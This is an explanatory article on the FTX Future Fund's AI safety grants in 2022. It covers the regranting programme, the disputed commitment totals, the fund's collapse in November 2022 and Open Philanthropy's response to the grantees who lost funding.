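# The collapse of the FTX Future Fund and the diversity of AI safety funding

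## AI safety funding in 2022 and the rise and fall of the Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund made grants and investments to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) was one of its main interests. It was part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and operated from late February 2022 until FTX went bankrupt that November. During that time it was one of the largest funders of AI safety research. Its collapse left some researchers without grants they were counting on and others trying to repay money before they could be ordered to, as Howcroft reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023).

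### What AI safety is and who paid for it

Within the field, "AI safety" usually refers to efforts to keep very powerful future systems from destroying humanity, as Kahn explained in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (2022). Kahn distinguished it from AI ethics, which deals with harms from existing systems, such as racist or sexist output. A large part of AI safety is alignment research, which UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes as the study of how to build and deploy AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. In 2022, alignment research ranged from a mathematician's theoretical work at Cornell to a contest to detect neural networks that suddenly change their behaviour under hidden conditions.

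Outside the AI companies, almost nobody had a commercial reason to pay for AI safety research, since much of it concerned systems that did not exist yet. The companies paid their own safety teams. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture cost a combined $19 million to $54 million a year. Government funding came later. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from a philanthropic funder, and the UK AI Security Institute did not open its alignment grant programme, now worth £27 million, until July 2025. An independent researcher or small nonprofit in 2022 therefore depended on a handful of donors.

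The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, pays for most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. By McAleese's count, Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety, roughly 12% of all its giving. Its median AI safety grant was about $257,000, but a few very large grants raised the average to $1.67 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which draws mainly on the fortune Jaan Tallinn made with Skype, began giving in 2019. It had given about $53 million to AI safety, but $30 million of that came in 2023 alone, so before the Future Fund opened it was a much smaller funder than the total suggests.

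The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made smaller grants, with a median of $25,000, often for one person to study or do research for a few months. It had given about $10 million to AI safety since 2017. About 40% of its money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so the two were not fully separate sources of funding.

### The launch

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, came to philanthropy through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. As an undergraduate he told the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, that he wanted to work on animal welfare. MacAskill suggested that he might do more good by earning a lot and giving most of it away. By 2022 Bankman-Fried was a billionaire, and according to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the FTX Foundation already had a climate programme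 and a fellowship programme in the Bahamas. The Future Fund was the part of the foundation that focused on the long-term future.

In its launch announcement, the FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. Some later press reports misreported these figures as $1 billion a year, or as $1 billion at a rate of $100 million a year. Nash (2022), in *EA updates for April 2022*, noted that even $100 million would put the fund at a similar level to Open Philanthropy, which had been the largest funder of projects connected with effective altruism in the years before.

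The team began with only four people. Nick Beckstead, who had made grants at Open Philanthropy, was chief executive, and the others were Leopold Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Avital Balwit joined before the end of June. Bankman-Fried supplied most of the foundation's money. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm Alameda Research, and Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, two senior FTX executives, also made major contributions. These three business associates of Bankman-Fried made up the foundation's board, according to a New York Times article that Khaleej Times reprinted.

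The foundation had no endowment either. Bankman-Fried told the Times in October 2022 that his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing", because too little of his wealth was liquid. Grants the fund had promised for 2023 or 2024 therefore depended on FTX still having money in those years.

### Three ways of choosing grants

Beckstead's team said its main aim for the first year was to test ways to give away money at scale, and it tried three. The first was regranting, in which a donor gives chosen individuals, called regrantors, budgets to grant at their own discretion. The second was an open call, which let anyone apply. The third was what the team called staff-led grants, which went to projects it had come across itself.

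*Future Fund June 2022 update* (Beckstead, 2022), dated 30 June, was the fund's first public accounting. It reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which 76, worth about $20 million, were for AI (FTX Future Fund, 2022).

| Stream | Grants and investments | Value | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | about $31M | 60, about $11M |
| Open call | 69 | about $26M | 15, about $5M |
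| Staff-led | 25 | about $73M | 1, about $5M |
| All | 262 | about $132M | 76, about $20M |

The columns do not add up exactly because of rounding, and elsewhere in the same update the open call's total is $27 million. AI received 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money, less than effective altruism itself ($34 million) or biological risk ($30 million). Most of the AI grants were small. Excluding the single staff-led item of $5 million, the other 75 averaged about $200,000.

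The AI line also leaves out some money that supported AI safety indirectly. The staff gave $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the field's discussion. Since the only staff-led item under AI was $5 million, the team must have filed the Lightcone grant under another heading.

The open call began on 28 February and closed three weeks later, with more than 1,700 applications. Initial reviewers scored each one out of ten. About 20% scored six or more, and the fund supported 18% of those, or around 60 of the 69 winners. The team decided on most applications within roughly two weeks, but it spent far more time than it had hoped on borderline cases and judged that its other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour. It did not plan to run another round in the next few months.

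The team had also hoped that the call would attract founders from outside the movement, such as people who had read a book about existential risk and wanted to start something. Few appeared, and most of the promising applications came from people who already worked on these problems or belonged to effective altruism. There was at least one exception in AI, a proposal from the Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine, which the team singled out as one it might not otherwise have considered. A commenter on the EA Forum objected that three weeks was very little time for an outsider with a full-time job to hear of the fund and form a proposal. That seems right, so the open call is weak evidence about how many such outsiders exist.

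Staff-led grants were few and large. The biggest were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker; about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups; and a $10 million investment in HelixNano for a Covid-19 vaccine. The article in Khaleej Times pointed out that Beckstead and MacAskill were advisers to Longview and trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

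The team had expected that the best projects in this stream would largely find money anyway, and by June its experience had confirmed this. More than half of the fund's money therefore went through a channel in which it partly paid for work that Open Philanthropy or someone else would have funded. But the team believed it would never have heard of most of the projects that regrantors brought in, and regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants. Each dollar the fund gave to AI safety therefore probably added more new funding than the average dollar across its whole portfolio, though this rests on the team's judgment of its own work after only four months.

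### November 2022

Early in November the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda's balance sheet depended heavily on FTT, FTX's own token. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX no longer had much of the money. FTX had spent it, invested it, given it away or promised it to others, according to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a news summary DeepLearning.AI published the following month. Federal prosecutors later accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at Alameda, and a jury convicted him in 2023.

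The fund's whole team resigned on 10 November. In their statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions" about the legitimacy of the businesses that funded the Future Fund. They expected the fund to be "unable to honor" many committed grants, and they gave grantees an address where the five of them would answer questions as private individuals. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

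Sources differ on whether the Future Fund team resigned on Thursday or Friday. Kahn gave Friday, as did the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023) in its digest of the Reuters story. Reynolds (2022), writing the next morning in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, gave Thursday, as did the Times.

### How much the fund promised and how much it paid

A committed grant is one that the funder has promised, whether or not any of it has been paid. The amount promised can be much larger than the amount paid. Building a Stronger Future, another of Bankman-Fried's nonprofits, had promised the newsroom ProPublica $5 million. Fortune (2022) reported that ProPublica had received a third of the money when FTX failed, and that the instalments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. A list of grants would show $5 million, although ProPublica had received about $1.7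 million.

Published totals for the Future Fund range from about $90 million to $210 million, and much of the spread comes from mixing commitments with payments. The June figure of $132 million and the $160 million that Fortune reported as awarded by 1 September both look like totals of commitments. According to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), however, the $160 million covered only commitments made by staff, and regrantors had promised over $50 million more.

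It is hard to tell which of the two totals is right. In June the team expected to make about $25 million of further grants soon, which would raise $132 million to nearly $160 million. This favours the smaller total. However, the fund listed grants and regrants on separate web pages, so a journalist could easily have picked up one figure and missed the other. ChainCatcher is a minor cryptocurrency site and deserves limited weight. "Over $160 million" is the safe statement, though $210 million is a real possibility.

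The low figure comes from the Times, which wrote that as of October the FTX Foundation said it had given away $140 million, $90 million of it through the Future Fund. The Times could not establish how much had reached recipients, but the $90 million is most likely money paid out, since the fund had committed more than that by June. If so, between $70 million and $120 million in commitments remained unpaid. The "around $100 million" in grants in EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry may also refer to money paid out. The $190 million reported by AP (2022) covers the foundation and related nonprofits together, across all causes.

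For AI safety alone, McAleese went through the fund's grants database and estimated about $32 million from February to August 2022. This fits the $20 million of June, with two more months of grants on top, and it fits the $30 million for AI safety in *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*. (At AI's June share of 15%, it would imply a fund of about $210 million, which is a small point in ChainCatcher's favour, unless AI's share had simply grown.)

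McAleese's estimate of $32 million leaves out grants made after 1 August because grantees had to return many of them in the bankruptcy, so the Future Fund probably promised somewhat more to AI safety. But the database lists promised grants, so the amount that grantees received was probably lower than the estimate. Finding out how much lower would require asking each grantee. Even so, $32 million in about five months is a large sum compared with the roughly $46 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in all of 2023.

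### The Anthropic investment

*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, following the New York Times, gives a far bigger number, saying FTX gave or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. Nearly all of that was one purchase of shares in Anthropic, a company that builds AI models and does safety research on them. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reports that Anthropic raised the $580 million in April 2022. Anthropic named Bankman-Fried as the lead investor and listed Ellison, Singh, Tallinn, Jim McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research as the others.

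FTX contributed $500 million of the $580 million round that Anthropic announced in April 2022. The resulting stake was around 8% of the company, according to bankruptcy court documents summarised in Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. Blockworks dates the purchase to 2021, which does not fit the April 2022 announcement.

All of this money was an investment, and none of it went through the Future Fund. FTX bought the shares through a subsidiary called Clifton Bay, according to Coinspeaker's *FTX Offloads Two-Thirds of Anthropic Stake for $884M amid Bankruptcy Proceedings* (2024). The collapse therefore affected Anthropic differently from a grantee. The estate had to ask grantees to return any grant money it wanted back, but Anthropic had its money and the estate had shares it could sell. The estate sold about two thirds of them in March 2024 for $884 million and the rest later,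 for about $1.3 billion in all, according to Cryptonewz's *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings*.

Other AI safety donors besides FTX also invested in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part in it, according to the EA Forum. Counting such investments as AI safety funding would inflate every donor's total, and would raise FTX's from about $30 million to more than $500 million. The smaller figure is the one that matters for researchers outside the companies.

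### Two kinds of diversity

People who worry about a field's dependence on a few funders may be concerned about donor diversity (how many independent sources the money comes from) or decision diversity (how many independent people or bodies choose what to fund).

A field can have decision diversity (many people choosing grants) without donor diversity (many sources of money), or the reverse. Suppose a field receives $10 million a year. If a single donor gives a hundred regrantors $100,000 each, a researcher whom one regrantor turns down can try the other ninety-nine, and an odd idea needs only one of them to like it. But if the donor goes bankrupt, all hundred budgets disappear at once. If ten donors instead put $1 million each into a pool that one committee spends, one donor's bankruptcy costs the field only a tenth of its money, but a researcher whose approach the committee dislikes has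 nowhere else to go.

The Future Fund's regranting programme was close to the first version. When announcing it, the FTX Future Fund (2022) argued that large funders do not always know about the best opportunities, and by June the team was pleased that the programme had brought a wider range of viewpoints into funding. More than a hundred regrantors had budgets, but all the money came from one source. The foundation named four donors, whose fortunes all depended on FTX and Alameda.

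The diversity of decision-makers was also limited. Beckstead's team screened each regrant before approving it. Staff-led grantmaking was the largest stream by value, and the team described it as continuous with what Beckstead had done at Open Philanthropy. The LTFF, by contrast, has its own decision-makers but gets a large share of its money from Open Philanthropy.

A single organisation can also have diverse donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the backers of one AI safety research group, which could lose any one of them and still have the others. Many of the Future Fund's smaller grantees, by contrast, were individuals living on one grant. The number of regrantors had mattered when they were looking for money, but it made no difference to them when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

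## The regranting network

The regranting programme made most of the Future Fund's AI grants, and by June 2022 the staff were more excited about it than about anything else they had tried. It was the fund's main attempt to spread decisions beyond its small team. How far it spread them depends on who the regrantors were, what they could do without staff approval, and how many used their budgets.

### How a regrant worked

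Beckstead's team designed the core of the programme in early January 2022, tested it with about 20 people from late February and opened it fully in early April. The staff invited the first group and later found some regrantors through their existing networks. Anyone else could apply by filling in a short form and recommending at least one grant. In the announcement, *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, leopold and Beckstead (2022) asked for people with good grant ideas that the fund would probably miss ("leopold" is Aschenbrenner's username). They leaned towards people without easy access to money, and warned that many of the effective altruists the team most admired would get no budget.

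*Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (Beckstead, 2022) explains that the team added some randomness to the selection of regrantors to make it fairer and to lower its "expressive stakes". When a draw partly decides who gets a budget, missing out is weaker evidence of the fund's opinion of a person. The team also used the draw to compare two versions of the programme, but did not explain how the draw worked.

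In the main version, each regrantor received a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, with most budgets near the lower end. The budget expired after about six months, but a regrantor who used it well could get more. In the other version, more than 50 "grant recommenders" had no budget but could send suggestions through a simplified form, and the staff gave those suggestions some deference. The staff normally approved a regrantor's choice unless they saw a problem, but a recommender presumably still had to persuade them that the grant was worth making.

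A regrantor came up with the idea for a grant, dealt with the grantee and then submitted the grant to the staff, who checked it for possible harm, conflicts of interest, effects on the wider community and fit with the foundation's charitable purpose. The staff were also less likely to approve money for organisations that effective altruist donors already supported, because they mainly wanted the programme to fund new things. They discussed grants that looked risky in dedicated Slack channels, considering legal trouble, bad publicity and interference with other grantmakers. A typical grant needed an endorsement from a second staff member and then an independent sign-off. Beckstead wrote that, for regrants, this process was mainly meant to avoid downsides, and that advice on improving the grant was optional.

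The staff usually answered within 72 hours, and sometimes faster. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full time. Leach soon had to answer a job offer from a law firm. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and Leach accepted it.

The fund deliberately let regrantors fund people they knew, as long as they disclosed any conflict of interest. In a comment on the announcement, a donor who made alignment grants independently objected that a ban on funding acquaintances would have blocked several of their most promising grants. Aschenbrenner replied that a diverse network was part of what made a regrantor effective, though the fund might still refuse a grant if it was uncomfortable with the conflict.

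Once the staff approved a grant, the fund paid the grantee directly. Regrantors never held the money, and they were not employees. The fund paid them according to the volume and quality of their grants, and part of that pay depended on whether the Future Fund later financed the projects they had started.

Oversight after payment seems to have been light. Elizabeth, who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass, received two grants worth $33,000 in summer 2022 to find or train research analysts. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, she recalls that her regrantor had let her use the leftover money for anything reasonable. Her project had ended before the bankruptcy, so she didn't need a replacement funder. The fund had paid her in full, and about 20% was unspent when FTX failed. She later tried to return that money to the bankruptcy estate, but she got no reply to months of emails and planned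 to give it to Feeding America, a food charity, instead.

### What the regrantors had funded by June 2022

The FTX Future Fund had set aside over $100 million for its 100 or more regrantors. By mid-June, according to the fund, they had committed about $31 million of it, including about $11 million in 60 AI grants that varied enormously in size.

| Size of grant | Number | Total value |
|---|---|---|
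| Under $50,000 | 110 | about $2M |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 47 | about $7M |
| $500,000 or more | 11 | about $23M |
| All | 168 | about $31M |

Eleven grants made up nearly three quarters of the money. AI funding was similarly concentrated, on a smaller scale. The largest regrant was $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant out of language models. The fund's published totals don't show which category this grant was in, but AI is the natural one, and the most obvious alternative, "Epistemic Institutions", totaled only $4 million, too little to include it. If Ought was under AI, it received nearly half of the AI money, and the other 59 grants averaged about $100,000.

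Those 59 grants probably included up to $490,000 for a summer course in machine learning safety, up to $250,000 for the research group AI Impacts to repeat a well-known survey of AI researchers, and $30,000 in prizes for papers on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it. Many others were career or study grants to individuals. More than 20 of these, of $3,000 to $20,000 each, funded university students to spend a summer on research, mostly in AI safety.

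As of June, the regrantors had committed $31 million of the at least $100 million set aside for them, which left at least $69 million to give. They were behind schedule, since about 40% of the time between the full launch and the deadline at the end of September had passed. At the same pace they would have committed about $75 million by the deadline, and even that overestimates their progress, because some of the $31 million dates from the pilot.

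The only later figure is from ChainCatcher, which puts regrantors' commitments at over $50 million around the start of September. If that is right, commitments had slowed over the summer, and up to half of the money set aside was still uncommitted with a month left. No total for October or November is known.

There is little reason to think the regrantors would have spent all of the remaining $69 million, so it should not be counted as money that AI safety lost. More than half of them hadn't made a grant by June. The $100 million was also a limit on what they could recommend, and the foundation, which had no endowment, still had to find the cash for each grant. If the regrantors had spent the full remainder and AI had kept its June share of the regrants (about 35%), the field would have received another $24 million.

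### How much the regrantors decided

The best evidence that the programme widened the range of decisions is the staff's report that they would not have known about a majority of the regrants by default. They judged these grants to be about as good as the ones they made in other ways. They also spent less than half as much of their own time per dollar as on the open call. (Dominik Peters, commenting on the update, asked whether the fund's comparisons between programmes counted the regrantors' time. This matters, since the fund was paying for that too.)

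However, the staff also estimated that about 80% of the regrants, by value, were grants they "probably would have been happy to make" without deferring much to the regrantor. This suggests that the regrantors helped mostly by finding projects, not by judging them differently from the staff. Only about $6 million went to projects that tested a different judgment, which the staff would probably have turned down or doubted if somebody else had proposed them.

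The 80% figure is weighted by value, so the 11 largest grants dominate it. The 157 smaller grants came to only about $9 million, and the estimate would still hold if the staff had doubts about two thirds of that money. The small grants, where AI safety had most of its grantees, may therefore have depended on regrantors' own judgment far more than the 80% figure suggests, though the fund gave no figure by number of grants to confirm this. The claim about unfamiliar opportunities is based on the number of grants, so it provides little information about the 11 large ones.

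There were also far fewer regrantors who made grants than regrantors with budgets. If a little over 100 people had budgets and more than half of them had made no grants, roughly 50 were active. If each large grant had one sponsor, at most 11 people directed nearly three quarters of the money. This is still a lot more than the four or five staff who ran everything else, and some idle regrantors might have found something to fund later.

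The staff could also refuse any grant. They said that they rarely saw proposals that looked harmful or inappropriate, but admitted that they might have lost some worthwhile ones by being cautious about uncertain risks. The pay scheme may also have subtly encouraged regrantors to choose projects the staff would like, because they earned more if the Future Fund later financed a project itself. This was a sensible way to reward people for finding good projects early, but not for backing ideas that the staff thought were wrong.

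The fund never published its list of regrantors, so it is harder to establish how many came from outside effective altruism. When it announced the programme, the fund promised more than a "who's who" of the movement, and it also said the programme was bringing in new people. But the staff recruited partly from their own networks and advertised the rest of the places on the movement's forum. They described one benefit of the programme as getting people in the effective altruism community to think about concrete things they could do. Most regrantors probably came from that community and so shared many of its views about which risks mattered and which kinds of people were promising. The staff's outside advisers also overlapped with the community. Beckstead said more than a dozen of them helped assess grants, and he singled out people at Open Philanthropy for thanks.

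The regrantors had even less say over which causes deserved money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism?* (2023), an article on Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried, describes how his top lieutenants met in a Bahamas penthouse in 2022 and worked out priorities for FTX's giving over two nights. They expected to give $300 million that year and as much as $1 billion in 2023, and they discussed the threats of pandemics and AI. A regrantor could disagree with the staff about which alignment researcher to fund, but a handful of people at FTX had already decided that alignment should be funded.

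### The dispute over secret names

In March 2022, a reader asked whether the fund would name its first regrantors, and Aschenbrenner answered that there were no plans to publish a list. The issue came up again in July in the comments on Beckstead's June update, after a user called quinn asked for a way to look up regrantors by the problems they cared about.

Several people defended keeping regrantors' names secret. Jeff Kaufman guessed that a public list would bring regrantors too many requests, which would defeat the purpose of relying on what they already knew about the people around them. Ryan Carey worried that applicants could use a public list to find the one regrantor willing to fund a harmful project that all the others had refused. A commenter called Gavin thought publicity would spoil regrantors' social lives, since every new acquaintance might be after money. A former grantmaker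 had told him that they left the job partly because of the flattery.

Gavin also acknowledged that secrecy could encourage nepotism, reward people for socialising with the right crowd in the San Francisco Bay Area, and leave regrantors without enough accountability. He still thought these risks were smaller, but he pointed out that the open call had given people without connections a way in, and asked how the fund would now reach them. He suggested that regrantors could post anonymous descriptions of what they were looking for, with a form attached. Linchuan Zhang, who commented as Linch, told people without connections to apply to the LTFF, which had more capacity to assess such proposals than many individual regrantors.

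Gavin's question was a good one because the fund's open call was over and it had just discontinued the public form for recommending a grant. A researcher who didn't know any regrantors could only hope that one would come across their work. In October, Carson Jones asked whether people seeking money should approach regrantors at all, and guessed from the secrecy that they shouldn't.

A researcher turned down by one regrantor can try another only if they know who the others are. Because the names were secret, the network gave well-connected people many chances and everyone else very few. Carey's concern was reasonable, but the fund's staff also guarded against it by screening every regrant for harm. Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking conflicts of interest themselves. Manifund, a later platform built on the same model, publishes each regrantor's name and reasons.

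### The review planned for October

The staff planned to run the experiment until October and then review the process and the quality of the grants more systematically. In June they guessed that the programme should continue in some form. They had judged it on seven outcomes but thought it was too early to tell on three: whether the new projects would turn out well, whether the new people would, and whether much of the money had been wasted.

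The partly random selection could have made this review unusually informative. In a comment on the June update, Parker Whitfill compared it to economics studies that use the random assignment of cases to judges. If chance had decided who gave out money, the fund could have tested a few years later whether certain kinds of grantmaker had made better grants. Whitfill also suggested approving some grants at random.

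There is no public trace of the review. On 18 October 2022 Carson Jones asked under the original announcement whether the programme had finished and whether regrantors could still make grants, but nobody answered in the thread. The team resigned just over three weeks later. The favourable verdict on regranting therefore rests on the staff's own assessment from June, when the full programme was about ten weeks old. Manifund cited the same assessment when it adopted the model.

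### One donor behind every budget

The staff built many safeguards into the programme, all against bad grants. They checked for harmful projects, conflicts of interest and legal risks, and they tested the system on a small group first. Spreading decisions across many people also limits the damage from bad grants, because one regrantor's poor judgment affects only one budget. None of these measures dealt with the possibility that the donor would run out of money or turn out to have stolen it.

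Suppose each donor has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If one donor supplies all of a field's money, the field has a 5% chance of losing everything that year, whether the donor employs one grantmaker or a hundred. If ten donors each supply a tenth and fail independently, the expected loss is the same, but the chance of losing half the money or more falls to about 1 in 16,000. Real donors are less independent than that, especially if their fortunes come from the same industry, so the benefit of adding donors is smaller in practice.

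The regranting programme failed immediately because a regrantor's budget was only permission to recommend grants. The staff had to approve each grant, and the foundation then had to pay it. Approvals and payments had both stopped by the time Beckstead and colleagues resigned, so regrantors could not use what remained of their budgets or fund grants they had promised but the foundation had not yet paid.

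Giving regrantors their budgets in cash at the start would have kept some projects going for a while, but it would not have removed the risk of clawbacks. As Elizabeth explains in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, the bankruptcy estate could most easily recover payments made in the 90 days before the failure, but it could also pursue older ones. The regranting programme was less than nine months old when FTX collapsed, so the estate might have claimed cash held by regrantors.

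Some people had noticed parts of the problem beforehand. In May 2022 Ian David Moss compared the Future Fund with Fast Grants, a quick-funding programme it had taken as a model. He argued that Fast Grants could operate loosely because it was tiny next to the $40 billion or more that the US National Institutes of Health gives out each year. FTX, by contrast, was on its way to becoming the largest funder in effective altruism and was building the system that others would rely on. Moss advised the fund to put more into process and communication, but saw no need for it to spend less or move more slowly. A few days later Peter Wildeford asked whether it had been a mistake to put "FTX" so prominently in the fund's name, since a scandal at the company could hurt the whole movement. Nobody from the fund replied. Neither Moss nor Wildeford raised the possibility that the money would disappear.

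Even after the collapse, it was easy to confuse diversifying decisions about what to fund with diversifying the source of the money. When Manifund announced its own regranting programme, it noted that MacAskill had recently cited regranting as one way to diversify effective altruism's funding. The Future Fund's programme did diversify funding decisions to some extent, particularly for small AI safety grants, but not the source of the money.

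## Open Philanthropy's response to grantees who lost their funding

On 10 November 2022, the day the Future Fund's staff resigned, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive Holden Karnofsky published a Q&A about FTX. He wrote that none of the money Open Philanthropy directed was invested in FTX or otherwise exposed to it. He said the organization still expected to spend billions of dollars over the coming decades on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community, the "longtermist" areas it had chosen for their effect on the long-run future.

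Karnofsky also warned that Open Philanthropy would have to raise its funding bar, the minimum expected value per dollar at which it would make a grant, because it would now be choosing among many more projects. He did not yet know how much higher the bar would be. In the meantime, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in all three areas, which he hoped would last about a month. It would still honour grants it had already promised, prevent damaging disruption to its core grantees and make some urgent grants, especially small ones that looked certain to pass a higher bar.

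The largest remaining funder therefore stopped most new grants just as the Future Fund's grantees began looking for money. The pause also affected applicants who had nothing to do with FTX. It ended around the turn of the year.

### The call for applications

Within days of the statement, Open Philanthropy opened a separate application process for people hurt by the collapse. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* (2022) invited applications from anyone in Open Philanthropy's three longtermist areas who had not received all the money the Future Fund had promised them. People could also apply if they had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors, or if they were affected indirectly, such as by expecting a grant from an organisation that the Future Fund was supposed to finance.

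The staff would judge these applications by the same standard as any others, based on whether the work was a cost-effective way to improve the long-term future. The only exception was that they would give some weight to stability and continuity. They expected to reject some applications, possibly a sizeable fraction. They aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner for urgent cases, but warned that borderline applications could take longer while the threshold for funding was still changing.

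Applying took little work. According to one applicant, the instructions on the form were to attach whatever had been sent to the Future Fund and not to write anything new. This saved time for people who had lost their funding, but it also meant that Open Philanthropy first assessed projects using proposals written for a different funder when more money was available.

A commenter asked whether Open Philanthropy would guarantee grantees against clawbacks, which might cost much less than replacing their grants. A staff member replied that Open Philanthropy did not expect to do this, but said that the details were still open and that worried grantees should apply anyway. Another commenter pointed out that a guarantee would give the bankruptcy estate a good reason to sue people it would otherwise have little reason to sue, such as graduate students with no savings, because a billionaire's foundation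 would have promised to cover their losses. The same commenter still thought that some form of insurance could make sense for projects a funder would not pay for outright.

### How many grants, and for how much

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published how many people applied, how many it funded or what it spent in total. Someone asked in a comment on the call for applications five months later, and the thread shows no answer. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, the annual review by the other co-chief executive, Alexander Berger, lists the programme among the year's highlights but gives no figures.

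The best evidence on AI grantees comes from Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher who moved into grantmaking to help with the emergency. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that "hundreds and hundreds" of people had been promised FTX grants that were now in doubt. Cotra had never made a grant before, but in about six weeks she made 50 for technical research. Most went to academics and some to AI safety nonprofits, often for work on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a neural network) or adversarial robustness.

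She gave no total. If her grants averaged roughly $200,000, as the Future Fund's smaller AI grants did, they came to about $10 million. That is only a guess, and grantees who had already received part of their money would have needed less. But it is consistent with Ajeya Cotra's (2023) estimate, in *New roles on my team*, that Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants totaled around $25 million in 2022 and a similar amount in the first nine or ten months of 2023. The Future Fund had made 76 AI grants by June and more over the summer, so with 50 replacements, a good share of its technical researchers probably got something.

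The only published sum is the $753,162 that Open Philanthropy recorded for the "career transition plans" of individual Future Fund grantees, updated in March 2024. This does not cover the whole response, because emergency grants to organisations are listed on other pages. Career transition grants may also pay for people to move to different work, so the sum is not evidence that the original projects survived.

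### Smaller efforts

Nonlinear, a small nonprofit connected to effective altruism, set up its own emergency fund. On 13 November it offered Future Fund grantees bridge funding of less than $10,000 each, through a form that took under ten minutes. The money came from its team and individual donors, not from FTX. Nonlinear described its budget as small but gave no figure. It later closed applications and sent people to Open Philanthropy and SFF. A grant of that size could cover a researcher's rent for a few months but not replace a typical Future Fund grant.

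In the comments on the offer, an anonymous user passed on second-hand allegations that Nonlinear had mistreated staff, and labelled the allegations gossip. Kat Woods of Nonlinear disputed them. The blogger Scott Alexander, who was directing donors to both efforts, told donors that he didn't know Nonlinear well and linked to the dispute.

In his email, which a forum user called JanB posted with his permission, Alexander also wrote that the former Future Fund staff were advising Open Philanthropy on the charities they had funded. He said he knew nothing beyond the public posts, so this is thin evidence, but the arrangement would have made sense. A commenter on Karnofsky's statement had suggested asking the old team which of its grants it was most enthusiastic about, because the team had already done much of the work of judging them. There is no sign that the former staff had money of their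 own to give.

Other large donors could help through Open Philanthropy. In its call, Open Philanthropy asked to hear only from people who might seriously give more than $250,000, though its employee Bastian Stern later set the threshold at six figures. Stern said donors could add to Open Philanthropy's own effort, which he acknowledged would largely free up its money for other things. Alternatively, they could ask it to forward certain kinds of applications, with the applicants' permission, so that someone other than Open Philanthropy would decide whether to fund them.

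### Why losing one funder raises another's bar

Suppose funder A has $4 million to give this year and funder B has $3 million. Seven projects each need $1 million, and both funders agree on how much good each project would do.

| Value of project | Paid for by, before B fails | Paid for by, after B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | A |
| 9 | B | A |
| 8 | A | A |
| 7 | A | A |
| 6 | B | nobody |
| 5 | A | nobody |
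| 4 | B | nobody |

While B exists, all seven projects go ahead, and the weakest one that A pays for is worth 5. When B fails, A still has $4 million but can now choose from all seven, so it pays for the best four, the weakest of which is worth 7. The project worth 5 loses its funding, although none of it came from B, because A would rather rescue the one worth 9.

This is good policy for A. The total value of funded work falls from 49 to 34, but it would have fallen to 30 if A had kept funding its original four projects. But A's rescue recovers only 4 of the 19 points that B's failure put at risk, and one of A's grantees loses its funding as a result.

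Open Philanthropy's reasoning was similar, but it also counted money nobody had promised yet. Berger (2024) explained in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy had predicted the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reducing global catastrophic risks (Open Philanthropy's name by then for its longtermist areas). Removing that prediction cut the money it expected for the field by more than half. Where it lacks better data, Open Philanthropy assumes that the total good done grows with the logarithm of spending. The value of one more dollar is then inversely proportional to spending, so halving spending doubles that value. A drop in expected funding of more than half should therefore more than double the value per dollar of the best unfunded project, and the bar for funding should rise to match.

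The rise therefore depended far more on a forecast of Bankman-Fried's future fortune than on the roughly $32 million the Future Fund had promised to AI safety. Berger called the forecast very wrong in hindsight.

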